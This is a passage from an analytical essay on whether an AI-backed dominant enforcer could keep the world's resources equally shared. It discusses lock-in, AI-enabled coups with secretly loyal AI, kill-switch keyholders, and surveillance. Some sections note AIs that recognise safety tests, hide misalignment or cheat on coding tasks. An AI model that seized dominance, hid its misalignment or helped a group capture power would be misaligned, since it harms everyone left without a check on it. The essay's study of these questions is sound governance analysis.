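Equal ownership of machines could restore some of the lost leverage. In Jordan's game, every unit of wealth gives its owner the same power, so equal wealth means equal power. A monthly payment from the state gives the recipient no such leverage, because they have nothing to withhold if the payments stop. Shares in a robot factory aren't much better if someone else commands the robots. The capital with kill switches that Trammell and Ho describe comes closest to wealth its owners could defend themselves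 with, but it would fail against anyone whose AI could disable the switches first.

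## The case for one dominant enforcer

The argument for a dominant enforcer has three steps. Equal shares need protection mainly from the strongest party, because it has the best chance of taking more than its share. A protector weaker than that party is unreliable, because the strongest party can defeat or bribe it. The protector must therefore be the strongest party.

Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument in *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that people without a common power over them have to treat each other as threats, and that promising to behave better doesn't help, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He wanted everyone to submit to one sovereign, either a single ruler or an assembly.

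Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting or joining forces with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear and a reason to submit to a sovereign. A superintelligent AI could remove that reason for whoever controls it. Hobbes's sovereign can also punish people only because it commands the combined strength of its subjects, whereas a ruler with an army of robots would not need its subjects' strength.

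### Coordination and the cost of defence

Bostrom makes a similar case for the whole world, arguing that a singleton could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers exist at the top level. One example is arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war. Another is a race to colonise space. If nobody owns the resources in space, whoever travels fastest gets the most, so colonists have a motive to burn what they find to travel faster. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that such a race would burn up the "cosmic commons" unless there is a singleton.

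Bostrom's list also includes extreme inequality. A state, an elite group or an individual might gain a decisive lead through superintelligence and use that lead to take enormous amounts of resources. The winner might then form a singleton, so a singleton could cause the inequality or prevent it, depending on who sets it up and when. These reasons support a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but they do not show that one body has to be able to defeat everyone else.

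Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, focuses on the waste caused by competition. He replied to Hanson in a November 2008 blog post, *Singletons Rule OK*. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Singletons Rule OK*, a later LessWrong post, Yudkowsky argued that a singleton need not do nasty things, and that it may be preferable to a world in which many agents compete for resources and have no security except constant defence and deterrence. If any agent could physically attack any other, each would use huge amounts of resources to protect itself. Without a central system of property rights for selling off the universe, he expected a race in which most agents would degenerate into beings that do little except spread and survive.

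The waste could be large. In Hirshleifer's contest model at *m* = 1, two equal rivals spend half of the disputed fund on fighting, and ten spend nine tenths. A dominant enforcer would also need weapons and surveillance, but it would not have to match rivals' spending.

But avoiding this waste would not make the shares equal. Yudkowsky's system sells the universe to the highest bidder, so whoever was richest at the start would get the most. The enforcer would also have to give every bidder the same budget to make the shares equal.

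### Many obedient AIs

The alignment researcher Seth Herd doubts that defence would work, though its burden might be bearable if it did. His 2024 essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* assumes that developers succeed in building intent-aligned AGI. The first group to have one could try to stop everyone else from building another, for example by sabotaging rival projects through software and then monitoring the world for new ones. Herd expects that the group probably won't try, because an early AGI may be too weak, its controllers may lack the nerve, and the attempt could escalate to nuclear war.

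More and more groups then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves, until someone tells theirs to build its own factories in secret and take over. It could build them underground or far from Earth. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack probably wins and the number of players keeps growing.

The risk of such an attack grows with the number of controllers. Suppose each controller independently has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one. With nine controllers, the number of nuclear-armed states, the chance of at least one attack within 50 years is about 36%. With a thousand, it is 63% in the first year alone. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely unless the AIs find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of yet.

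One commenter on the essay argued that its premises conflict, because if the first to attack wins, the first group with AGI could have stopped everyone else, and if stopping everyone else is too hard, a later attacker couldn't do it either. Someone replied that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, so cautious leaders may put it off until the worst actor goes first. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology. Another suggested that more players could make the world safer because everyone else would naturally ally against an aggressor, in which case the 0.1% would fall as the number of controllers rises.

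The Prisoner's Dilemma may also be the wrong comparison. In that game, each player does better by attacking even if it knows the others never will. A controller who is content with an equal share would attack only for fear of being attacked first. If such controllers could reliably watch each other, they would have little reason to strike. Herd considers surveillance by a loosely cooperating coalition of AGIs, though he worries about its effect on privacy. His argument is therefore much stronger for a thousand hidden AGIs than for five that everyone can see.

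### How a dominant enforcer could last

Powerful regimes have usually fallen within a few generations. Rulers died and their successors wanted different things, soldiers changed sides, and foreign armies invaded. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023, written in 2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes of instability. An institution could then pursue fixed goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This would be an extreme form of *lock-in*, an arrangement so stable that later generations cannot change it.

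The institution first has to preserve its instructions. A written rule that gives everyone the same share would soon have to be applied to cases its drafters never considered, such as copies of one person who have lived separate lives for decades. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds as well as text, such as AI systems that have discussed the rule at length with the founders and can judge how it applies to new cases.

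Digital storage could keep such a mind unchanged. Suppose each copy the institution keeps has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data. A majority vote among three copies gets that point wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five gets it wrong about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the institution would keep the copies far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteor could hit them all.

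The institution also needs agents that carry out the instructions faithfully. An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals, so the institution could often reset its AIs to a state that other AIs have thoroughly tested. If a job requires an AI to learn for a long time, a copy that has learned less could supervise it. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies of the original judge, give them the evidence in different orders and let them debate. If they still disagreed, it could pick an option that is clearly not catastrophic. An institution that was very worried about drift might even halt philosophy and technological progress so that no new dilemmas arise.

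Finally, the institution has to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If AIs do all the work it depends on, people cannot bring it down by striking or deserting. It would mainly need to stop others from building weapons that could rival or destroy it, and from leaving for parts of space it does not control. The most thorough method would be to assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times world output at the time. But if output grew 200-fold, as it does in *AI 2040*, this would cost 3.5% of output, even if computing got no cheaper. Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

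This case depends on the strong assumptions that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and that developers can align it. Aligning AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. *AGI and Lock-in* presents the arguments about storage and defence as solid and those about alignment and drift as less certain. The main risk it identifies for defence is cybersecurity, since a hack might do more damage in a centralised world. An encounter with a powerful alien civilisation could also end the arrangement.

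The most important assumption is that the institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". Because the analysis covers only whether that dominance could last, it cannot show that equal shares require dominance. The same methods would preserve a dictator's wishes as effectively as an equal division. But an institution could let later generations amend the shares by resisting every source of change except a popular vote.

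Finnveden and colleagues also suggest a way around the commitment problem. Parties that disagree could jointly design AI systems to serve a compromise, and give these systems enough military power to enforce it. A rising party could then credibly promise an equal split, because it could not later break the promise. Each side would still have to make sure that the AI served the compromise and not whoever had built it.

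### How one could arise

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how one project could gain such dominance without anyone planning a world government. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide what it should obey, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say, including over later changes to the rules. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board would control that too. The project might be able to automate over 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and claim the resources of space. At some point, the project alone would determine the world's future. It could still give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

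How likely an AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how much the project can do without outsiders. A project that overtakes everyone within months using its own chips and factories could do it, but probably not if it needs foreign suppliers or its rivals soon catch up. Forethought thinks current evidence cannot rule out the extreme case, though it describes its note as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

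The project's chance of becoming a world government also depends on who runs it. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless they get access to the models. A consortium of governments would be harder to stop because it would have more military power and fewer potential enemies, and it might contain the whole semiconductor supply chain. Broad participation can therefore make dominance more likely, although it also gives more governments a say in how the project uses its power.

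This process does not by itself lead to equal shares. The project could enforce them, but its board would decide whether to. Forethought recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the models, take shortcuts on safety or launch an attack before the project becomes too strong. But the commitment problem applies to these reassurances, so the project would have to give outsiders something beforehand that it could not later take back.

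### When the enforcer has to exist

Bostrom notes that a singleton set up in advance could lead to a more equitable distribution than one formed by whoever gains the decisive lead. Before anyone knows who will win, every party has some reason to agree to share, as insurance against losing everything, but once there is a clear leader, it can refuse.

Even in advance, strong countries have less reason than weak ones to agree to equal shares. Suppose the alternative is a winner-take-all race. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so equal shares would give it 4% of resources. If it cared only about the average outcome, it would accept equal shares only if its chance of winning was below 4%. If it valued resources in proportion to their square root, it would accept at any chance below 20%. India has about 18% of the world's people, so its limits would be 18% and 42%. A government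 whose companies lead in AI would probably rate its chances too highly to accept, while countries that are behind would be glad to.

Individuals who might win have even less reason to agree. The head of an AI company who could win everything would get only one eight-billionth of the total under equal shares. Even if the value they placed on resources grew only with the square root of the amount, they would prefer to race if their chance of winning were above 1 in 90,000. Only someone who cares about fairness, or wants little more than the comfortable life an equal share would provide, would choose the enforcer.

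It is therefore easier to agree on an enforcer early, but an early enforcer would be weak. No international body today could defeat the United States or China. If they agreed to create an enforcer, it could become dominant only after it had very capable AI. Until then, the states building the AI could break the agreement, and they would be more tempted to do so as they got closer to success.

For this period, Forethought proposes an interim arrangement with a fixed end date, like the one that first governed the satellite organisation Intelsat. Countries might join more readily if they did not have to settle the final division yet. But they would renegotiate after several years of rapid AI progress, when one of them might be far stronger than the rest. Herd hopes instead that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI will see the danger, declare a moratorium on building more, and share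 the benefits broadly to win other governments over. This would require those leaders to share when they had the least need to.

### Land reform as a precedent

No one has ever enforced equal shares for the whole world, but governments with overwhelming power inside one country have sometimes taken land from the rich and given it to others. In Japan, the headquarters of the Allied military occupation ordered such a reform in 1946, according to *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, by the country's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries. The government bought 1.74 million hectares in total, including all the tenant farms of absentee owners, whatever resident landlords rented out beyond one cho (about one hectare), and land beyond three cho that owners kept for themselves. About 47% of the population belonged to farming households at the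 time, according to *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad, 1948).

Economists disagree about how the reform affected growth. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that it led farmers to use more machines and raised agricultural income. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, attributes the growth of farming to other causes, possibly better technical knowledge and the return of fertiliser. *The Fable of Land Reform* argues that the reform slowed productivity growth, because local elites had used leases to lend to farmers. But all three describe a transfer of wealth away from landlords, which matters more here than the effect on harvests.

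The landlords didn't get their land back after the occupation ended in 1952. Japanese law still limited the size of holdings, and the former tenants now had both land and votes. An overwhelming power may have been necessary to divide the land, but others could maintain the division after that power left. AGI could make this harder to repeat if ordinary owners no longer had enough leverage to defend what they received.

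*Autocracy and Redistribution* (Albertus 2015) uses data from around the world going back to 1900 and finds that land redistribution is more common under dictatorship than under democracy. This contradicts the common expectation that poor majorities will vote to take land from the rich. An early draft, *Democracy and the Threat of Redistribution in Latin America*, counted roughly 140 million hectares of land expropriated in the region between 1951 and 1990. Although authoritarian regimes redistributed more than democracies, their policies also varied more.

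Redistribution required more than strength. In *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, a chapter of *Autocracy and Redistribution*, Albertus argues that the ruling group must be separate from the landowners and must face no legislature, court or bureaucracy able to block it. Dictators usually face fewer such obstacles, but one who depends on landowners for support has no reason to take their land. The book's index lists foreign occupation among the origins of such splits between elites. This fits the Japanese case, where the American officers who ran the occupation did not depend on Japanese landlords.

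Peru's land reform shows how an enforcer's motives can affect redistribution. In 1961, the largest 1% of landowners held 80% of the country's private land. Between 1968 and 1980, military regimes expropriated about 15,000 properties, or 45% of all agricultural land. In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, Albertus collected the expropriation decrees and compared 23 regions year by year to test whether the regimes had targeted regions with powerful landowners, poor peasants, earlier guerrilla violence or support for a rival party.

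Only the presence of powerful landowners consistently predicted more expropriation. Raising land inequality from one standard deviation below average to one above roughly doubled expropriations, a difference of about 600 properties per region over twelve years. Part of this effect is automatic, since the law set a maximum size for estates and unequal regions had more estates above it. But the regime chose that rule and later lowered the limits.

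The landowners had been powerful enough to influence the army's budget and training, yet the regime took their land. This supports the claim that a strong enforcer can take resources even from a country's most powerful families. But the land went mainly to peasants who already worked on the estates and were best able to organise resistance. Landless workers and indigenous communities, who were among the poorest, got little or nothing. The regime therefore distributed land largely according to people's ability to resist, which is closer to bargaining based on power than to equal shares. Meanwhile, the army doubled in size and its funding more than quintupled.

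Two other dictators, Augusto Pinochet in Chile and Carlos Castillo Armas in Guatemala, used similar power to return land to owners who had lost it under the previous regime. Both appear in *Political regimes and redistribution* (Albertus 2011), which lists autocratic leaders in Latin America who carried out large expropriations between 1935 and 2008. The leaders on the list stayed in office for a median of 5 years, compared with 1.5 years for all autocrats in the region. Albertus attributes their longer survival to expropriation, though leaders who last longer also have more time to expropriate. A guarantee of equal shares must outlast its founders, so even five years is far too short.

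The same dissertation finds that democracies also redistribute when elites are politically weak, as they are after a revolution. Dictatorship is therefore not essential, but those who would lose from redistribution must be too weak to stop it, and those in charge must want it.

### The gap in the argument

The argument for a dominant enforcer similarly relies on the premise that anyone who tries to take more than an equal share must face a force they cannot beat. A dominant enforcer could supply this force, but so could a coalition.

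Suppose four powers have 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of the world's military strength. None of them is dominant, but if the strongest breaks the rule and the other three unite against it, it faces more than twice its strength. In Hirshleifer's model, its chance of winning would be 30% at *m* = 1 and about 7% at *m* = 3. A single enforcer would need to be stronger than all four together only if all four might unite against it, and if they did, hardly anyone with power would still want equal shares.

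The step about bribery also has a gap, because a strong protector, like a weak one, may take a bribe. An enforcer resists bribes because it does not want what the briber can offer, or because somebody would find out and punish it. Being stronger than everyone else does not give an enforcer the right motives, and it makes the enforcer much harder to punish.

The first step also applies to the enforcer. If shares need protection from the strongest party, they need protection from an enforcer that is stronger than everyone else.

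A coalition can replace a dominant enforcer only while no single party has more than about half of all military strength. If AGI gives one party 60% of it, the others cannot outmatch that party even by uniting. That party would then be the only one strong enough to guarantee equal shares, but it would also gain the most from breaking the guarantee.

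## Why a dominant enforcer might not keep the shares equal

A promise to keep everyone's share equal is credible only if somebody can make the promiser regret breaking it. Nobody can do this to a dominant enforcer, because the strength that lets it enforce the rule would also let it defeat everyone else, even if they united.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed the general problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned that guards would not keep wives faithful because nobody could trust the guards either. A second guard could watch the first, but a third would then have to watch the second, and so on, while the number of guards is finite. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, a character finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

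Hurwicz distinguishes the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which also includes every illegal move the players could make. Enforcement succeeds if the consequences make illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. A dominant enforcer can deter everyone else by punishing illegal moves, but nobody can deter the enforcer this way, so it will keep the shares equal only if whoever controls it prefers to.

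Hurwicz thought Juvenal too pessimistic, and described several ways to end the chain of guards. Corrupt inspectors may have corrupt supervisors, but if the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them. Three guards can form a circle in which the first watches the treasure and the third guard, the second watches the first, and the third watches the second. Some guards are "intervenors", his word for people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power or standing to restrain others. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, as when spikes in a parking lot slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit.

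Elections and circles of guards stop working against a dominant enforcer. Voters can remove officials only because police, soldiers and clerks act on the result, and an enforcer with a robot army could ignore the result. A circle of three guards fails once one guard can beat the other two. The remaining safeguards are intervenors and any devices installed before the enforcer became dominant. A faithful dominant enforcer is therefore possible, but people would have to get it right the first time.

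An enforcer could also dominate everyone else but be divided internally, with its controllers watching one another. Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a percentage up to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation that also advanced their own careers. The officials' self-interest was enough to stop the corruption, but only because they were outside the chain of bribes and could have people arrested.

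### How a dominant enforcer could fail

In the simplest failure, the controllers keep some of the resources they are supposed to distribute. Suppose 100 people control the enforcer in a world of eight billion. If they kept 1% of all resources and claimed that enforcement required it, each would hold about 800,000 times an equal share, while everyone else would lose only 1%. Enforcement does use resources, and outsiders who cannot inspect the accounts could not tell how much the enforcer needs and how much its controllers keep for themselves. In the attack inequality, the controllers' chance of winning, *p*, would be close to 1 and the fraction destroyed, *d*, would be close to 0, so neither the risk of losing nor the damage would deter them.

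Even if the original controllers are honest, a smaller group could take the enforcer from them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use AI to seize power. The head of an institution could deploy AI systems loyal to him personally, or someone who helps train the systems could give them a secret loyalty. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. These dangers exist without a dominant enforcer too, but having one makes them worse, because no other army or company would be strong enough to resist the group that captured it.

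Human enforcers create some friction because they may refuse orders. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, credits the Nuremberg trials and the reaction to Milgram's obedience experiments with helping to create a norm that people must refuse illegitimate orders. Robots would refuse such orders only if someone designed them to, which takes longer than building robots that simply obey. Good intentions don't prevent misuse either. The chapter gives the example of Google, whose employees wanted to avoid doing evil but kept an enormous amount of readable email in one place. A foreign state hacked the company, and the US government demanded customers' data through national security letters. An enforcer that has to count everyone and inspect most of the economy would hold far more information than Google's email contained.

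The competition to run the enforcer may also favour the wrong people. Foresight Institute calls this adverse selection, because the greater the power on offer, the harder people compete for it and the less likely it is that all of them have good intentions. In Hirshleifer's contest model with *m* = 1, two equally able rivals have chances of winning proportional to how much each values control. If a candidate who wants to own everything values control nine times as much as one who would keep the shares equal, the greedy candidate wins 90% of the time. The other candidate might dread that outcome enough to fight just as hard, which would make the odds even. But an honest winner then becomes a target for everyone who wants the position, and the individuals who hold it could be blackmailed.

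Others may attack before the enforcer is ready. Foresight Institute warns that even approaching the point where a sudden takeover looks plausible could be fatal, because those who fear becoming its victims have reason to strike first. Suppose two patient powers have even odds in a war, and one is about to complete an enforcer that it controls, which will raise its chance of winning from 50% to almost 100%. Under Powell's condition, war is unavoidable unless fighting would destroy at least a third of everything. An enforcer that served both powers would not shift the odds this way, but each would have to be confident beforehand that the other had not secretly built in an advantage.

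The AI may also not share the goal of equality, whatever its controllers want. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several failures of current training methods, including systems that recognise when their safety is being tested and systems that sometimes conceal their misalignment. A dominant enforcer would be especially hard to test, because developers would observe it while they could still shut it down, but the guarantee depends on how it behaves once nobody can.

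A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of AI-enabled coups thinks that people who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other humans to control it. The commenter acknowledges that if the AI then handed power to the plotters, that would be some evidence that alignment worked. The same risk applies to a lawful enforcer with a small staff, which has fewer people who could betray the guarantee but also fewer who could notice the AI undermining it.

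In a 2026 episode of the podcast AXRP, Guive Assadi argues that people should give AIs property rights so that the AIs come to depend on the system that protects everyone's holdings. Even selfish AIs might then leave human property alone, because stealing it would undermine that system and each AI might fear being the next victim. This reasoning does not restrain a dominant enforcer, which doesn't need the property system to keep what it has. Even if there are many AIs, protecting property might not keep the shares equal. *dos capital* points out that if AIs can own capital, they will earn the best returns on it and end up controlling all of it. Humans could then keep every asset they started with while their share of the total shrank towards zero.

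### When an honest enforcer makes a mistake

A dominant enforcer could faithfully apply a bad rule forever. Suppose its founders close the list of claimants on a fixed date. If the population then grows tenfold and the original holders pass nothing on, nine people in ten have no share, even though the enforcer is doing exactly what its founders asked. People under an ordinary government can point to a neighbouring country that has a better rule, move there, or rebel, but none of these works against a single enforcer that covers the whole world.

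In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan identified two things that keep tyrannies from lasting. A totalitarian regime has to find successors who still believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it also has to expose those successors to demoralising outside influences, or it will fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan concluded that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the succession problem and any political movement towards world government. A dominant AI enforcer would pose both dangers, because it could store its founders' instructions indefinitely and would have no rivals to keep up with.

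Robin Hanson worries that a world government could destroy itself with a single decision. In his Overcoming Bias post *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live 83 years, that person needs about a thousand safe moods in a row. A world government whose mood changed every second would need about 10²⁰ safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. If it destroyed itself, there would be no other powers to take over its place and resources, as there would be if it were one of many.

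Even if an enforcer had a 0.1% chance each year of making a fatal mistake, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. Under the staged release in *AI 2040*, it would still have most of the resources left to distribute after that thousand years.

A commenter on Hanson's post replied that government moods do not flip at random. In the United States, for example, a new mood has to last for years before its supporters fill Congress. The AI judges that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe might be steadier still, because the institution could reset and cross-check them. This is a good answer to the worry about passing moods, but it does less against a mistake that all the judges share, because copies with the same flaw would vote for the same wrong answer.

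Hanson's *Our Likely Future Filter* describes another way for a stable government to fail. People who settle distant stars might become powerful enough to return and contest control of Earth, so a government that wants to stay in power could stop them from leaving. Once technology had stopped advancing, it would not need to be flexible or innovative to keep doing so. Some commenters doubted that any government could last the half billion years this might require. But even an enforcer that lasted a shorter time could make equal shares nearly worthless by giving everyone an equal claim on the galaxy and forbidding anyone to use it.

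### The dispute over *on owning galaxies*

In a 2026 online debate about whether present law could restrain whoever controls the strongest AI, *on owning galaxies* argues that property lasts only as long as power backs it. It cites the Aztecs, who lost their gold to the better-armed Spanish. It also asks whether a chief executive with an AI aligned to himself would resign because the board had the legal right to remove him. If he would not, a written promise of equal shares would probably not restrain a dominant enforcer either.

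Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that this was only one of several possible futures. Companies already train their AIs to follow a written specification, which tells them to serve users well and obey national law, among other things. If a superintelligence followed a successor to that document in the spirit the company intended, it could preserve existing institutions. The specification would probably let a corporate board change some of the commands, and Alexander expects the government to demand a seat on the board once it understands what is at stake.

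Alexander thinks subverting this would take too many accomplices. A chief executive would have to replace the alignment team with loyal and extremely competent people, who would then have to retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1% of patients he dislikes.

Several commenters disagreed. One noted that Stalin gained control of the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that the head of an AI company may already have more control over appointments than Stalin did. Alexander answered that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams had criticised its chief executive, quit and founded competitors. Unlike Stalin, the head of an AI company is also still subject to a government that could act on critics' warnings.

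The argument depends on how many people a plot needs and how reliable they are. Suppose each accomplice independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet. A plot that needs twenty accomplices stays secret only 12% of the time, but one that needs three stays secret 73% of the time. If careful appointments raise that chance to 99% per person, even the plot with twenty accomplices stays secret 82% of the time. Someone planning a coup could therefore weaken Alexander's protection both by using automation to reduce the number of accomplices needed and by appointing loyal people who are more likely to keep quiet.

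The accomplices may not know they are taking part. Another commenter suggested defining the official specification as whatever document carries the company's cryptographic signature and appears at a certain web address. A leader with access to the signing key could publish a new version at the last moment and tell the AI to follow it. Each step in setting this up would look harmless. And if the company as a whole agrees to exploit everyone else, no one inside it needs to keep the plan secret from colleagues.

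Participants also debated whether the AIs would follow the specification at all. Critics pointed out that current models cheat on programming tasks. Someone answered that training accidentally rewards this kind of cheating, and that models mostly follow the specification elsewhere. The essay's author replied that companies wrote these specifications for chatbots and included little about what a system should do if it could take over the world. OpenAI's specification tells its models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. An AI that follows this instruction might refuse to help someone steal another person's share, but it would not try to stop the theft. Equal shares would therefore need an enforcer with different instructions.

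Alexander's argument is persuasive for a world that still has several strong parties. He says a coup would succeed only if the company's lead were so large that all other companies and countries together could not stop it. A dominant enforcer has that lead by definition. The government that might arrest the plotters would have no power over the enforcer, and the competitors that dissenting employees might join would be too weak to challenge it.

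Carrying existing law forward would not make shares equal either, because existing law protects very unequal holdings. Alexander cites a scenario in *AI 2027*, an earlier publication of the AI Futures Project, in which everyone has enough but even the richest tycoons rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs". People would have to write equal shares into law before law-abiding AI could protect them.

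### Ways to bind the enforcer

How well rules constrain an enforcer depends on what happens when it breaks them. Several proposals try to bind a powerful AI project in advance, and for each it matters who could still act if the project ignored the agreement.

Forethought favours a project run by several governments because if one becomes authoritarian, the others can oppose it. A private company's AGI would probably answer to a chief executive, who could outwit the board or collude with it. Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States is unlikely to give up enough power for a global project. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project.

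Forethought also argues that going from one person governing to a hundred million is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, whereas going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion is a gain of only about one. This may be a fair way to count the moral views a government represents, but it is a poor way to judge an equal-share guarantee, because people left out of government would have no vote on whether they receive anything.

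Member governments could resist a violation only while they hold something the violator needs. If all the machines were in one country, that country could seize them and ignore the others' votes. The others would then need armies that were still effective, or technical control over the AI. They would also have to want to resist. If five members have 20% of the votes each and an 80% majority can change the shares, four of them can legally take the fifth's share. Requiring unanimity would prevent this, but any single member could then block attempts to correct a mistake.

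Countries could manipulate the voting rule. After AGI, they might expand their populations very quickly with digital citizens, or with artificial wombs and robots that raise children. Under one person, one vote, a country with 10% of the voters could reach half by growing ninefold if other countries' populations stayed the same. If each country had one vote instead, about 100 of the smaller ones would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore recommends votes that roughly reflect population at the start and then stay fixed, though it acknowledges that these weights could become very disproportionate as populations change. Fixed votes protect members from a sudden loss of influence only as long as the project keeps counting votes.

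A time limit has a similar weakness. Under the interim arrangement that Forethought recommends, members would renegotiate once they understood the problem better and had advanced AI to advise them, which would help prevent a mistaken rule from becoming permanent. But the mandate would expire when the project was at its strongest. If the existing controllers stay in charge until everyone agrees on a replacement, they gain by refusing to agree. If their authority lapses automatically, they have to hand over the machines as well as give up their formal positions. The satellite organisation Intelsat could safely use such a deadline because it had no means of conquering its members. An AI project would be comparable only if its members could switch it off when the mandate ended.

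Another approach spreads ownership among investors instead of dividing votes among governments. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares widely around the world. Any one country's holdings might be capped at perhaps 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, and powerful people everywhere would have a personal stake in seeing that promise kept. Part of Bostrom's case is that the plan is feasible, since investors, courts and companies already know how to work with shares.

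The result would still be far from equal. Global wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. Bostrom estimates that stock ownership is slightly more unequal, at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned by the United States alone would score about 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes, because it would exclude 95.8% of humanity. Open investment would be less unequal than that, but people too poor to buy shares would depend on governments or charities to buy some for them.

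Voting power could be more concentrated than profits. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and a special class carries 1,000. If 1% of all shares were in the special class, their holders would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom says that these numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too. But with such a share structure, a company could pay everyone equal dividends while a handful of people decided whether to keep paying them.

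Open investment gives outsiders more concrete ways to respond to a broken promise than the other proposals do. Foreign governments could sue in American courts if the company had a legal duty to benefit the public. As a last resort, they could seize any data centres the company had on their territory. Bostrom also mentions hardware that keyholders could disable remotely if enough of them acted together.

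The number of keys required to disable the enforcer's hardware strongly affects both how many violations are stopped and how many shutdowns are needless. Suppose there are nine keyholders, each with an independent 70% chance of acting after a real violation and a 5% chance of acting without good reason in some other crisis. If any one of them could disable the hardware, they would almost certainly stop a violation, but would also cause a needless shutdown in 37% of other crises. If all nine had to agree, they would stop only 4% of violations. If five had to agree, they would stop about 90% of violations and cause a needless shutdown in only about one in 30,000 other crises. These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, which would be false if the enforcer could threaten or persuade several of them at once. The switch is also useless if the enforcer can move to hardware without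 one, so the keyholders must act before it builds its own chip factories.

Bostrom intends the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence. He concedes that if progress is very fast, regulation will fall behind and the outcome will depend on the values and competence of a few people in key positions. Those people would have to be intervenors in Hurwicz's sense.

The AI itself could also be made an intervenor. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. An article for Lawfare contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and would break the law for their principals' benefit. Governments would use AI agents for high-stakes work only if the agents had been trained to refuse orders that violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law. Every robot soldier could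 then refuse to join a coup, which would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide.

The designers would first have to decide which law applies. Kolt and colleagues list options such as the law where the AI operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is based. The choice would matter greatly for an enforcer operating across the whole world and eventually other star systems. Kolt and colleagues also present obedience to law as a minimum standard for good behaviour rather than a complete solution, and their case for it relies on legitimate institutions making the law. An enforcer's controllers could capture the legislature, lawfully abolish equal shares and then order their law-abiding AI to collect the surplus. To prevent this, the AI would have to follow a rule that its controllers cannot change alone. But if nobody can change the rule, mistakes become permanent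 again.

Training may also fail to make AI systems reliably obedient. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that O'Keefe and colleagues treat AI systems like ordinary software in wanting to make unlawful conduct technically infeasible, or at least prohibitively difficult. Developers train these systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line, so nobody can reduce that behaviour to fixed rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that it would be naive to assume the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

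If the controllers ordered a law-following AI to break the guarantee, the AI could refuse. This is a stronger protection than a treaty clause because it does not require a rival army. But controllers who can retrain the AI could make the next version obey. An outsider would therefore need a veto over retraining and a way to verify that the deployed system is the approved one. The other proposals also require outsiders to keep some control over the machines. If outsiders acting together can reliably stop the enforcer, it is no longer dominant in the full sense.

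### How faithful it would have to be

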